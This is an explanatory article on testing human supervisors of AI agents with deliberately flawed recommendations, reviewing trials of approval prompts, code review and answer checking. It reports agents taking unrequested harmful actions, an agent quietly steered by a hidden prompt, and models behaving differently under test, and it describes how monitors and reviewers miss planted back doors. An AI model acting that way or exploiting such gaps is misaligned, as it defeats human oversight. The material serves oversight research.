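# Testing human supervisors of AI agents with deliberately flawed recommendations: scenarios, blinding and pass thresholds

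## What a seeded test is and why approval records are not enough

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions with tools, such as editing files, running commands, sending email or booking travel. It may first ask a person, the supervisor, to approve an action. The supervisor can accept the agent's recommendation, reject it or escalate it to somebody else. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee the systems that the Act classes as high-risk. A seeded test checks whether the supervisor would stop a bad recommendation. The tester places deliberately flawed recommendations among sound ones and records which ones the supervisor rejects or escalates.

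Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, to fix a bug. The agent asks to list the files in a folder, run the tests, install a package, and run the tests again, and the programmer clicks to allow each request. By evening the log holds a hundred requests and three refusals. That is about normal, as Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of such prompts. It is impossible to tell from the log whether the programmer read the requests, because most of the commands were probably safe, as Anthropic acknowledges, and someone who read them all carefully would also have approved nearly all of them.

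Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many users click by reflex, and notes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude submits for approval. The comparison is suggestive but fairly weak, because a plan contains far more to disagree with than a single command. People who read both with equal care would still reject more plans.

Good and poor supervision can produce the same approval log. If 30 of 1,000 requests are flawed and the supervisor stops only those 30, the log shows 970 approvals and 30 refusals. It shows the same totals if 200 of the requests are flawed and the supervisor stops 30 of those but approves everything else, including the other 170 flawed requests.

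Asking supervisors how they review requests helps a little, since the log entry is the same whether they read a request carefully, skim it or approve it by default. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default (respondents could tick more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers suspect the true share is higher, since few people like to admit it.

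Refusals are no easier to interpret. One interviewee asks the agent why it wants to delete something and, if the reason is good, prefers to do the deletion by hand. The log then shows a refusal even though the supervisor found no fault in the request.

### Items with a known answer

The log doesn't show the right answer to each request. An employer could have an expert review every request again, but would then be paying for the supervision twice, and where real faults are rare, the expert might read thousands of requests to find a handful. In a seeded test, the tester starts from the answer and writes or alters recommendations so that they contain known faults. The tester mixes these seeded items with sound ones, which somebody has checked beforehand and which the supervisor should accept. Every decision then falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the item was flawed and whether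 the supervisor accepted it.

| | Supervisor rejects or escalates | Supervisor accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **Seeded item** (flawed on purpose) | Catch (a) | Miss (b) |
| **Sound item** (known to be correct) | False rejection (c) | Correct acceptance (d) |

The catch rate is the share of seeded items that the supervisor rejects or escalates, a / (a + b). The false rejection rate is the share of sound items that the supervisor rejects or escalates, c / (c + d). Prevalence is the share of all reviewed items that are flawed. In a test with only seeded and sound items, it is (a + b) / (a + b + c + d). For example, if a supervisor reviews 20 seeded items and 180 sound ones, and rejects or escalates 12 of the seeded items and 9 of the sound ones, the catch rate is 60%, the false rejection rate is 5% and the prevalence is 10%. The tester chooses the prevalence of a test and can set it far from that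 of ordinary work. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) uses a script of 18 agent actions, 7 of which go beyond what the user wanted, a prevalence of 39%.

Both rows of the table matter, because a supervisor who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate but is useless. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, points out that a test which scores only catches rewards suspicion. It proposes placing true but surprising statements beside the false ones, so that a candidate who strikes out whatever looks odd loses marks.

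The second row is hard to fill when a tester mixes seeded items into live work, because the other items come straight from the agent and nobody has checked them. A few may contain real faults. If the tester counts them all as sound, the tester will record a false rejection when a supervisor correctly rejects a faulty one. To measure the false rejection rate, the tester therefore needs verified items, or at least a second check of every unseeded item the supervisor rejected.

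With these definitions it is easy to write down what the approval log leaves out. Call the prevalence p, the catch rate C and the false rejection rate F. Then

approval rate = p(1 − C) + (1 − p)(1 − F).

The approval log shows only the supervisor's overall rejection rate, R, which depends on three unknowns: the share of real requests that are flawed (p), the share of flawed requests the supervisor rejects (C), and the share of sound requests the supervisor rejects (F). A seeded test measures C and F, so in principle p can be calculated as (R − F) / (C − F). With R at 3%, C at 60% and F at 2%, p is about 1.7%. But if F is really 3%, p is zero. Because an error of one percentage point in F changes the result this much, the estimate is unreliable unless the test is very large. It also assumes that supervisors treat seeded items just as they treat real ones.

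### Why a supervisor misses a flawed item

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of checking for oneself. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that was effectively a seeded test. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers graded 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%, so experience helped, but their accuracy still fell by nearly half when the suggestion was wrong. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, had already concluded from earlier studies that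 the bias affects both novices and experts and that training and instructions do not prevent it.

The vigilance decrement is the decline in people's detection of rare events the longer they watch for them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes people as poorly suited to long passive monitoring. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers found a similar decline in the supervision of agents, with the catch rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. It is less clear whether this is the classic decrement. A radar operator mostly waits, whereas someone approving commands is clicking all the time, so the fall may be due as much to habit as to tired attention.

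Neither term explains why a supervisor accepted a particular seeded item. The supervisor may not have looked at it, may have looked but been unable to tell that anything was wrong, or may have been able to tell and let it through anyway. The table puts all three cases in the same cell, although they need different fixes.

Users often choose not to review an agent's actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 study of agents and file systems, classed 80 of 290 reports as cases of automatic approval, in which users had switched on a mode that lets every action through without a prompt. They accepted the risk because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests". Telling such users to be more careful will probably achieve little unless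 the number of prompts falls.

A supervisor who does look may not have enough information to judge the request. The command `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises any code the script contains. The file-system study counted 31 reports in which the approval prompt was uninformative in this way. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in working products consist of a raw command on a single line, and some products ask whether to allow the action without giving any context, so the user has to guess. Gaube and colleagues list the availability of information as a separate precondition from the ability to notice a warning sign and the ability to interpret it. A low catch rate mostly reflects the design of the screen if the information is missing, but it reflects the organisation's choice of supervisor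 if the information is there and the supervisor lacks the expertise to use it.

Some supervisors see the fault and do not act. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that effective oversight requires more than knowing about a risk. The supervisor also needs the power to change the outcome, enough self-control to follow through on a decision, and the intention to do the job properly. In one of their examples, an office requires anyone who overrides the system to file a report. People who doubt they could justify an override in writing may let the output stand. Productivity targets that reward fast acceptance could have the same effect.

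Even a small amount of extra effort can discourage people from correcting an error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. This is consistent with people noticing errors and leaving them, but does not prove it, because people who expect a correction to be tedious may also look less hard for errors.

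To tell these cases apart, a tester has to collect more than the click. The software can record whether the supervisor opened the file behind the command and how long the prompt stayed on the screen, although a long delay may only mean that the supervisor was away. Afterwards, the tester can give the same person the same item with plenty of time and ask directly whether anything is wrong with it. Someone who then finds the flaw at once had the knowledge to catch it. An interview may then show whether the supervisor noticed the flaw the first time, but people's memory of a routine click may be unreliable.

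### From radar screens to AI advice

The practice of planting false signals predates AI advice by several decades. In 1964 the psychologist Donald Broadbent noted that others had often suggested mixing artificial signals with the rare real ones that radar monitors and industrial inspectors look for, in order to make these watchers more efficient. People later used planted signals to measure the watchers as well, and have mixed the two aims ever since.

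Airports adopted seeded tests on a large scale. Threat image projection software randomly inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real baggage while the screener works. A screener who spots a weapon presses a button, and the system reveals whether the image was fictional. If it was not, the team treats it as a real threat. If the screener misses a fictional weapon, the conveyor belt stops and a message reveals the test.

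The US Federal Aviation Administration began installing the system at large airports in 2000. In Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?*, an adviser to the agency said the concept was then about ten years old but had not been practical until personal computers were fast enough to run it. Officials hoped the fake weapons would make screeners more diligent, and they wanted to use the stored responses to judge how well security teams performed.

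*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes tests for AI advice called reliance drills, which secretly degrade an AI system's advice to see whether the user notices. The paper compares them to phishing simulations, in which companies send fake scam emails to their own staff. The drills are meant to detect over-reliance, which the paper defines as following AI advice on a problem that the user would solve more effectively alone. This is narrower than a miss in the table above, which includes accepting a flawed command that nobody in the supervisor's position could have seen through. The paper reports no trial, though it outlines one with about 150 medical students.

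Flawed agent actions are harder to seed than threats in airport baggage tests. A gun is a threat in any suitcase, so testers can insert a picture of one into the image of any bag. An agent's action, however, may be flawed only in relation to what the user asked for. One of the faulty actions in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* is a telephone call to the airport, which is ordinary on a travel day and was a fault only because the task had not included a call. A library of stock errors won't cover cases like that, so the tester has to know the task as well as the command.

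## What published tests of agent supervisors have found

In its trial with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic avoided that problem by planting commands so clearly dangerous that a tester could reject them without thinking much about the task. A research vendor recruited the testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, so their own projects were never at risk. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so an approval never ran anything dangerous. Anthropic also put the same commands through auto mode, an automatic check that blocks actions it classes as irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment.

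The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The 95% confidence interval, which allows for chance in who took part, is about 11.6% to 15.8%. The automatic check blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked only 6 that the check allowed. By subtraction, both blocked 137 commands and both allowed 110.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
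|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

In this trial, testers caught few of the commands that the software check missed. They stopped 6 of the 116 commands it let through (5%), compared with 15% of those it blocked. If the two kinds of miss were unrelated, the testers should have stopped about 16 of the 116, so the commands that got past the check were probably harder for people to recognise too. Blocking a command whenever either the tester or the check objected would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the check stopped by itself. A person who saw only a few doubtful commands might do better than these testers, who were clicking through a long series of prompts.

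The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. This makes it unlikely that the later commands were simply harder to recognise. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall is a difference between people who saw it early and people who saw it late. Testers who got through more than 50 prompts may have been quicker and less careful from the start. Anthropic does not say how it chose when to make the swap, so it's hard to know how much of the fall is due to such differences between testers.

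### What the 13.6% leaves open

The trial gave each tester only one item, so it cannot provide individual scores. The 13.6% result could mean that every tester had about a one-in-seven chance of stopping a dangerous command, or that one tester in seven would stop nearly all of them and the rest would stop none. An employer would want to redesign the prompts in the first case and choose different reviewers in the second.

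The testers also had little to lose. A developer whose production database is at stake may read more carefully than someone working in a test environment for a fee. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which gave them a reason to be careful that most developers at work don't have. It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

Anthropic reports no false rejection rate from the trial, for either the testers or the check. This matters more for the check, since software that blocked every command would have scored 100%. In ordinary use, Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts, so they cannot be wrongly rejecting much more than 3% of the sound ones. If the testers behaved similarly, they were four or five times as likely to reject a dangerous command as an ordinary one, so at least some of them were reading the commands. Anthropic says that about 10% of sessions at one customer,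 the payroll company Gusto, include a block by the check, but does not say how many of those blocks were correct.

Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it published the result in the announcement that made auto mode the default. The announcement does not list the dangerous commands, and a check will tend to do well on cases that its maker considers clear. In an outside test, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, planted synthetic attacks in records of real coding work. The check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Those rates are close to the 11% it missed in the trial, so the 89% it caught is at least plausible, but there is no similar outside evidence for the figure for people.

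Anthropic also compared the two kinds of approval in real work. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, and had a model grade how harmful each action was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database. Of the sessions in auto mode, 2.4% did. This comparison is weaker evidence than the trial because users were not randomly assigned to a mode and may choose manual approval for different work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, which are not typical.

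Even a low catch rate on prompts overstates the protection that people provide, because many users have reduced the number of prompts they see. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic counts 5% who allow every shell command and another 43% whose rules are nearly as permissive, for example because they allow any Python or Node.js program. About 62% of users had at some point switched prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts off. If dangerous commands were spread evenly over sessions, and nobody could stop one in that quarter, a catch rate of 13.6% on prompts would fall to about 10% overall.

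### Faulty code that passes its checks

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 people, most of them intermediate Python programmers, who used a coding agent to write six short functions each. The researchers controlled the agent's output so that each participant received two correct functions, two with a visible defect and two with a silent one. Participants had to pass automatic checks before handing in their work, and the researchers had told them that these checks covered only basic functionality. Code with a visible defect failed the checks and a comment pointed to the problem, while code with a silent defect passed.

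Participants could not hand in work that failed the checks, so the test was whether they repaired the silent defects. They repaired 28 of 71, or 39% (one participant did not attempt the last task). The repair rate varied widely between tasks.

| What the function does | Silent defect | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Merges overlapping classes in a room | Also merges classes that run back to back | 1 of 12 |
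| Lists who attended each class | Drops members from their second class | 3 of 12 |
| Reports each machine's latest status | Keeps the first reading instead of the latest | 4 of 12 |
| Orders a waiting list | Keeps a member's first-listed request instead of the earliest | 5 of 11 |
| Merges duplicate tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different when sorting | 6 of 12 |
| Adds up members' charges | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 |

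The defect in the first function was a single character, "less than or equal to" where the code needed "less than". The catch rate was 8% for this defect and 75% for the one in the last function, a difference the researchers had not noticed in piloting. The 39% therefore depends mostly on which six defects they used, and is not a reliable estimate of how often programmers catch bad code.

Requiring a repair is also stricter than requiring a catch, because a supervisor who rejects faulty code has done the job even if somebody else has to fix it. Dissanayake and colleagues used the logs to trace where each of the 43 failures happened. In 6 of them, the participant ran only the compulsory checks. In 23, they ran a generic check, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own code. In 5, they tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect. In another 5, they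 produced output that exposed the defect but didn't see what it meant, and in the last 4, they recognised the defect but failed to repair it. If those 4 count as catches, the catch rate rises to 45%.

So most people who missed a defect did something that looked like checking. In the charges function, for example, only a charge followed by a refund would have exposed the fault, but someone could test a cancelled charge, get the right answer and move on. These participants would have looked diligent in a log that only counted tests or clicks.

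Participants' confidence was also a poor guide to whether they had repaired the defect. After 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5, and their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had repaired the defect. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a little more informative, averaging 4.14 for defects they repaired and 3.49 for those they missed. But the ratings were informative mainly in comparisons between one person's tasks, since people use such scales differently.

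Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of this gap must come from the time spent fixing the defect, so it does not establish that slower reviewers are better. The researchers also tracked participants' eyes and heart activity, but neither reliably predicted who would catch a defect.

Programming skill seems to have helped. Beginners repaired 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

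The catch rate rose from 10 of 36 (28%) in the first round to 18 of 35 (51%) in the second. Between rounds, the researchers showed participants the results for their first three solutions. One participant said the failure suggested "there might be a trap in the questions" and led them to check more thoroughly. Participants checked beyond the compulsory tests about as often in both rounds, but in the second their checks were better targeted and they understood the results better. Practice may explain some of the improvement. Still, the first-round rate is probably the better guide to people who don't expect planted faults, and the second-round rate to people who do.

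A visible failure may also make people more alert for a short time. Participants repaired 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 attempts came from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

### Judging an agent's finished answer

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies that used mistakes made by a real agent rather than planted errors. The agent was Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system that browses the web and runs code for its user. The researchers already knew the right answers or worked them out. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm, and eight people took part in both of the first two.

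In the first study, participants ran the agent themselves on three tasks at once: putting a pizza in an online shopping basket, collecting tuna recipes from a website, and comparing the cost of annual passes and daily tickets for an aquarium. Participants and agent together got the pizza wrong in 1 of 9 attempts, the recipes in 5 of 10 and the aquarium in 10 of 12. These figures exclude runs that hit technical errors or ran out of time. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website and remarked that this defeated the point, but let the problem through, adding "I'm just gonna trust it".

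The second study separated checking from running the agent. Participants looked at finished tasks and judged whether the answer was correct, with the help of one of three summaries: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to the evidence, or a list of what the task required and what the agent had assumed. Two of every three answers were wrong. The percentages in the paper correspond to these counts:

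| Summary | Wrong answers judged rightly | Correct answers judged rightly |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 |
| Text with links | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 |
| Requirements and assumptions | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 |

The list of requirements looks best, but each summary was tested on different tasks, so its tasks may just have been easier. Participants' reasons are more informative. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. But a reasonable process can still include a wrong price or an unread page, and the flowchart emphasized the steps while hiding such details.

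For the third study, the researchers built a new interface around the list of requirements, linked it to the agent's full log and tested it against the ordinary log. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with each interface, and half of the answers were wrong. Accuracy was 72.9% with the ordinary log and 77.1% with the new interface, but with so few participants this small difference is weak evidence of an improvement.

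The overall accuracy also does not show which kind of judgement improved. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues do not report the counts, but only one set of counts is consistent with their figures for accuracy and average confidence.

| | Ordinary log | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
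| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Average confidence when accepting a correct answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

The catch rate was 54% with both interfaces. All of the gain in accuracy came from two fewer false rejections. People found errors faster with the new interface, which is useful if they have many answers to review.

The confidence ratings are more worrying. With the ordinary log, participants were noticeably less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a correct one, so an employer could have sent the unsure cases to a second reviewer. With the new interface that difference disappeared, and participants were if anything slightly surer of the wrong answers. The researchers suggest that a row of green check marks may be the reason, because the interface marked a requirement as met whenever the agent's log listed it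 as met. The groups were small and the same people contributed several judgements, so the finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

These participants accepted 22 of the 48 wrong answers, even though they had good conditions for checking. Judging the answers was their only job, they had about five minutes for each one, and they could redo the task themselves in a browser. Several said they would not make that effort in everyday life.

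### Steering experts between two defensible options

All of these tests need items with a right answer, but much of what an agent recommends has none, such as which of two respectable statistical methods to use. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin studied such choices. They asked 50 specialists in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, to work with Claude Code on data from a fictional farming cooperative. The specialists had to estimate an advisory programme's effect on farms and then recommend whether to expand or end it.

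During the task, participants faced four analytical decisions, each with two defensible options. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) gives the example of whether to measure yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost. For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and participants did not know this. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a hidden prompt told the agent which option to favour, but also to stay honest, never falsify data and change its view if the data clearly went against it.

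Participants chose the agent's side 86% of the time, where 50% would mean no influence. An option was therefore 72 percentage points more likely to be chosen when the agent favoured it, so at least 72% of these decisions would have gone the other way if the coin toss had made the agent favour the other option. As KIberblick points out, the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, but an effect this large is very unlikely to come from flexible analysis.

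The agent's effect on the final recommendation is less clear. The side it was assigned at that step moved the recommendation by 17 points, which could be chance (p = 0.069). But in an exploratory analysis, the coin flips alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The agent may have shaped the recommendation mostly through the earlier choices about method. If so, its influence would be hard to see for anyone who reviewed only the final step.

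Afterwards, participants could mostly state their decisions correctly, and over half felt the recommendation was more theirs than the agent's. When the researchers asked for reasons, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

Unlike a seeded test, this trial has no catch rate, because there was no error for anyone to miss. Approving a command that wipes a database is a mistake, but an analyst who measures yield per hectare because the agent made a good case for it hasn't made one, and may be right to save the effort if the options are equally good. The harm, if there is any, would come from thousands of analysts using the same agent and all leaning the same way.

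Because only chance decided which side the agent took, Herdağdelen and colleagues can attribute the difference to the agent. Seeded tests usually don't allow this. When a supervisor accepts a planted bug, the tester can't tell whether the agent's advice was the cause, since the supervisor might have written the same bug alone. A tester could combine the two methods by giving some supervisors a flawed recommendation and others the same problem with no recommendation, then comparing their errors.

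*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from Apollo Research, cites the 86% in warning that people who approve an agent's proposals may only rubber-stamp them. The trial gives limited support to this reasonable worry, because it showed that experts follow an honest agent when both options are sound. The same experts might well have objected to a plainly wrong proposal. By coincidence, 86% is also the share of Anthropic's paid testers who approved the dangerous command, but that figure measures approval of a harmful action, not agreement with sound advice.

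### How far the results can be compared

The three catch rates can't be compared directly, because the studies defined a catch differently and gave different instructions. The rate was 14% for dangerous commands, where a catch meant clicking "no"; 39% for silent defects in code, where it meant repairing the code; and 54% for wrong answers, where it meant giving the right verdict. Anthropic's testers thought they were there to code, while the people judging Magentic-UI's answers knew they were there to find errors. The rates do rise with the share of flawed items, from one prompt in a session to a third of the functions and half of the answers. People tend to miss more faults when faults are rare, but these studies can't show that because too much else differed between them.

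People stopped fewer of the clearly dangerous commands than of the functions with a wrong comparison sign, even though the commands should be easier to recognise as faulty. The kind of fault therefore does not explain the order. The most likely reason is that many testers never really read the prompt, but Anthropic did not measure reading, so it cannot confirm this.

The most consistent finding across the studies is that people's own accounts of their work are unreliable. Programmers were confident in code that was wrong, and a better-looking interface made people more confident in wrong answers without helping them find more of the errors. Most of the analysts didn't mention the agent in their explanations. Employers will therefore learn little by asking supervisors whether they are checking properly.

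None of the studies gives a reliable score for an individual participant, because each person saw too few faults. Anthropic's testers each saw one dangerous command, Dissanayake's participants two silent defects, and participants in the last Magentic-UI study four wrong answers. Someone who catches half of all faults on average has a one-in-four chance of missing both faults in a two-fault test. Only the Magentic-UI studies report how people treated correct items in enough detail to calculate a false rejection rate.

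Nobody seems to have tested the human reviewers who help supervise AI agents at the leading AI companies. Software monitors there watch the agents at work and pass a small share of cases to these reviewers. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures of roughly 100,000 flagged records a week, of which staff read about 50. Outside testers have planted faults to see what automatic checks miss, but Pistillo and colleagues found no comparable published test of the reviewers.

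## Choosing the purpose and the setting of the test

An AI company that wanted to test those reviewers would first have to decide what it wanted to learn, such as whether a new reviewer is ready for the job or how many faults get past the software and the reviewers together. These questions need different tests, and the results should go to different people.

| Purpose | What the tester scores | Who sees the result |
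|---|---|---|
| Qualifying one supervisor | That person's catch rate and false rejection rate on a fixed set of items | The supervisor and whoever assigns the work |
| Measuring a team | The team's pooled rates, broken down by type of fault and workload | The managers who set staffing and design the approval screen, without names |
| Measuring the whole chain of monitors and people | The share of seeded items that nobody and nothing stops, and the time taken to stop the rest | Whoever answers for the system |
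| Training | Each answer, as the supervisor gives it | The supervisor, immediately |
| Reporting to a regulator | The same rates, with the number of items and who built them | The regulator and any outside auditor |

Qualifying an individual supervisor takes the most items per person, because one or two faults give very little evidence about any individual. Candidates also need items of equal difficulty. The silent defects in Dissanayake's study varied widely in difficulty, so a candidate who happened to receive the easy ones could outscore a more careful colleague.

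Even a good qualifying test only measures what someone can do when they try. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on AI in software security, therefore proposes separate indicators for competence and vigilance. The competence indicator is the reviewer's catch rate on seeded faults without AI help, measured at intervals. The vigilance indicators are the catch rate on seeded faults over time and a comparison of how often the reviewer overrides the machine with how often the machine is wrong. Ghanem also wants organisations to log and time drills in which staff practise halting the system. The paper reports no new experiment, so nobody knows yet how well these indicators work together.

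Override rates need to be compared with error rates carefully, because a supervisor who never overrides a reliable agent may still be reviewing its actions. If the agent is wrong once in 1,000 actions, a perfect reviewer who sees 200 of them has an 82% chance of meeting no error. Ghanem claims that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero is not reviewing, which is too strong for a reliable agent.

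To measure a team, a tester can give each person only a few items and pool the answers. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, recommends inserting synthetic failures, known bad outputs or replays of near misses into the approval stream. The tester knows the right answer to an invented case, but somebody has to establish the right answer to a past case by reviewing it with enough time and resources. The tester then compares the right answers with what reviewers catch under their normal workload.

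This comparison shows how much the workload worsens reviewers' performance, provided that similar people do both reviews. If senior experts do the unhurried review, the gap in performance will also reflect their greater expertise.

Reid and colleagues would use the test results to limit how much each person reviews. An organisation would set a maximum load per reviewer for each level of risk, and track the catch rate on seeded errors, the age of the queue, approvals per hour and the time spent on each item. When the load exceeded the limit, it would slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Reid and colleagues don't suggest a figure for the limit, which presumably depends on the work.

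A training exercise should tell supervisors straight away which items were flawed, but that feedback spoils the exercise as a measurement. Dissanayake's participants did much better once they had seen their first results. An employer that wants a baseline should measure it before training starts.

A company that reports its results to a regulator has an incentive to plant flaws that are easy to catch. Pistillo and colleagues want outside assessors or the government to examine what AI companies report, and they doubt that voluntary arrangements will be enough. They point out that redactions removed most of the decisive evidence from the most extensive independent assessment so far, which the evaluation group METR carried out at Anthropic.

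### Testing the monitors and the people together

Pistillo and colleagues propose two seeded tests for companies that use AI agents to do AI research. They want the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a US government body, to develop a reporting standard that would draw on both tests.

In one test, the tester plants flaws throughout the agents' activity, such as a code change with a hidden back door. The score is the share of flaws that get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. In the other, the tester plants flawed proposals for decisions that the company reserves for people, such as whether to start a large training run or release a model. The score is the share of these proposals that people override.

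As worded, the first score seems to count a flaw as found even if a monitor flags it and nobody reads the flagged record, because it defines a missed flaw as one that neither the monitors nor the people identify. Anthropic's staff read only about one flagged record in 2,000. If a tester planted 1,000 flaws, the monitors flagged 900 and staff picked flagged records at random, they would probably read none of the 900. The company could then report that only 10% of the flaws got through, even though nobody had read the other 900.

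Software filters and summarises the flags before staff see them, so staff do not pick at random, and a serious flaw should have a better chance of reaching them. But the overall score would mostly measure the filter, so it would be more useful to report each stage separately. If monitors flag 90% of planted flaws, 20% of those reach a person, and people catch 60% of what reaches them, then people catch 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.6, or about 11%, of all the planted flaws. To estimate the rate at which people catch flaws with any precision, the tester has to place flaws directly in the small queue that people read.

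Speed matters as well. Pistillo and colleagues cite an incident in which OpenAI's monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but 2.5 hours then passed before anyone stopped the run. A test that scored only whether the supervisor caught the problem would count this as a success. They propose adding up the delays from action to flag, flag to review, and review to fix. They also warn about surges in flags. At Anthropic's rate of 50 records a week, a reviewing team would need nearly two years to clear 5,000 flags, though people would presumably work faster in an emergency.

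The test of reserved decisions needs sound proposals too, or executives who turned down everything would get full marks. Decisions of this size are also rare. A company would struggle to hide enough flawed proposals among the real ones to calculate a meaningful percentage, so a separate exercise would be more practical.

Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the human reviewers, though a company may have run one privately. They quote Anthropic's statement that it did not extensively evaluate its summarising and human review steps, and they note that OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work. They also caution that seeded tests probably overstate detection in real work, because people and AI models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested.

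Planted flaws may also be easier to spot than the agent's own. Ghanem offers a way to check this, with a ratio designed to show whether the system that builds something and whoever verifies it have the same blind spots:

ratio = share of all outputs that are faulty and approved / (share of outputs that are faulty × miss rate on planted faults).

Suppose that 10% of an agent's outputs are faulty and a reviewer misses 40% of planted faults. If the agent's own faults were just as hard to spot, 4% of all outputs would be both faulty and approved. If the true figure is 6%, the ratio of actual to expected is 1.5, and the seeded test has overstated the reviewer's ability to catch real faults. Measuring the true figure requires someone to find the agent's real faults first, so an employer could afford to do it only on a sample.

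### What an approval test leaves out

Approving proposals is only one part of supervising an agent. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory to describe three kinds of work. People steer the agent before it starts by setting its task, limits and permissions. They monitor it while it runs, which includes responding to approval prompts, and they audit its work afterwards. To step in usefully at any stage, they need to know what the system can and can't do, see what it is doing and have some control over it.

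One of their cases shows what a test of approvals could miss. The laboratory asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those, but it used a single fly to represent the group. That fly happened to be close to the group's average, so the result fell within the accepted range and passed the benchmark. The researchers found the problem only when they reviewed the agent's steps. Someone checking the agent's commands one by one could easily have approved them all, because none was dangerous.

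For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found a similar range of work, plus a stage in which the developer and the agent plan the task together. Twelve of the 17 worked for Microsoft, as did the researchers, so practices elsewhere may differ. Some developers treated passing tests as a guarantee that code was correct. A seeded item that passes its tests would reveal this mistake, but a dangerous command in a prompt probably wouldn't.

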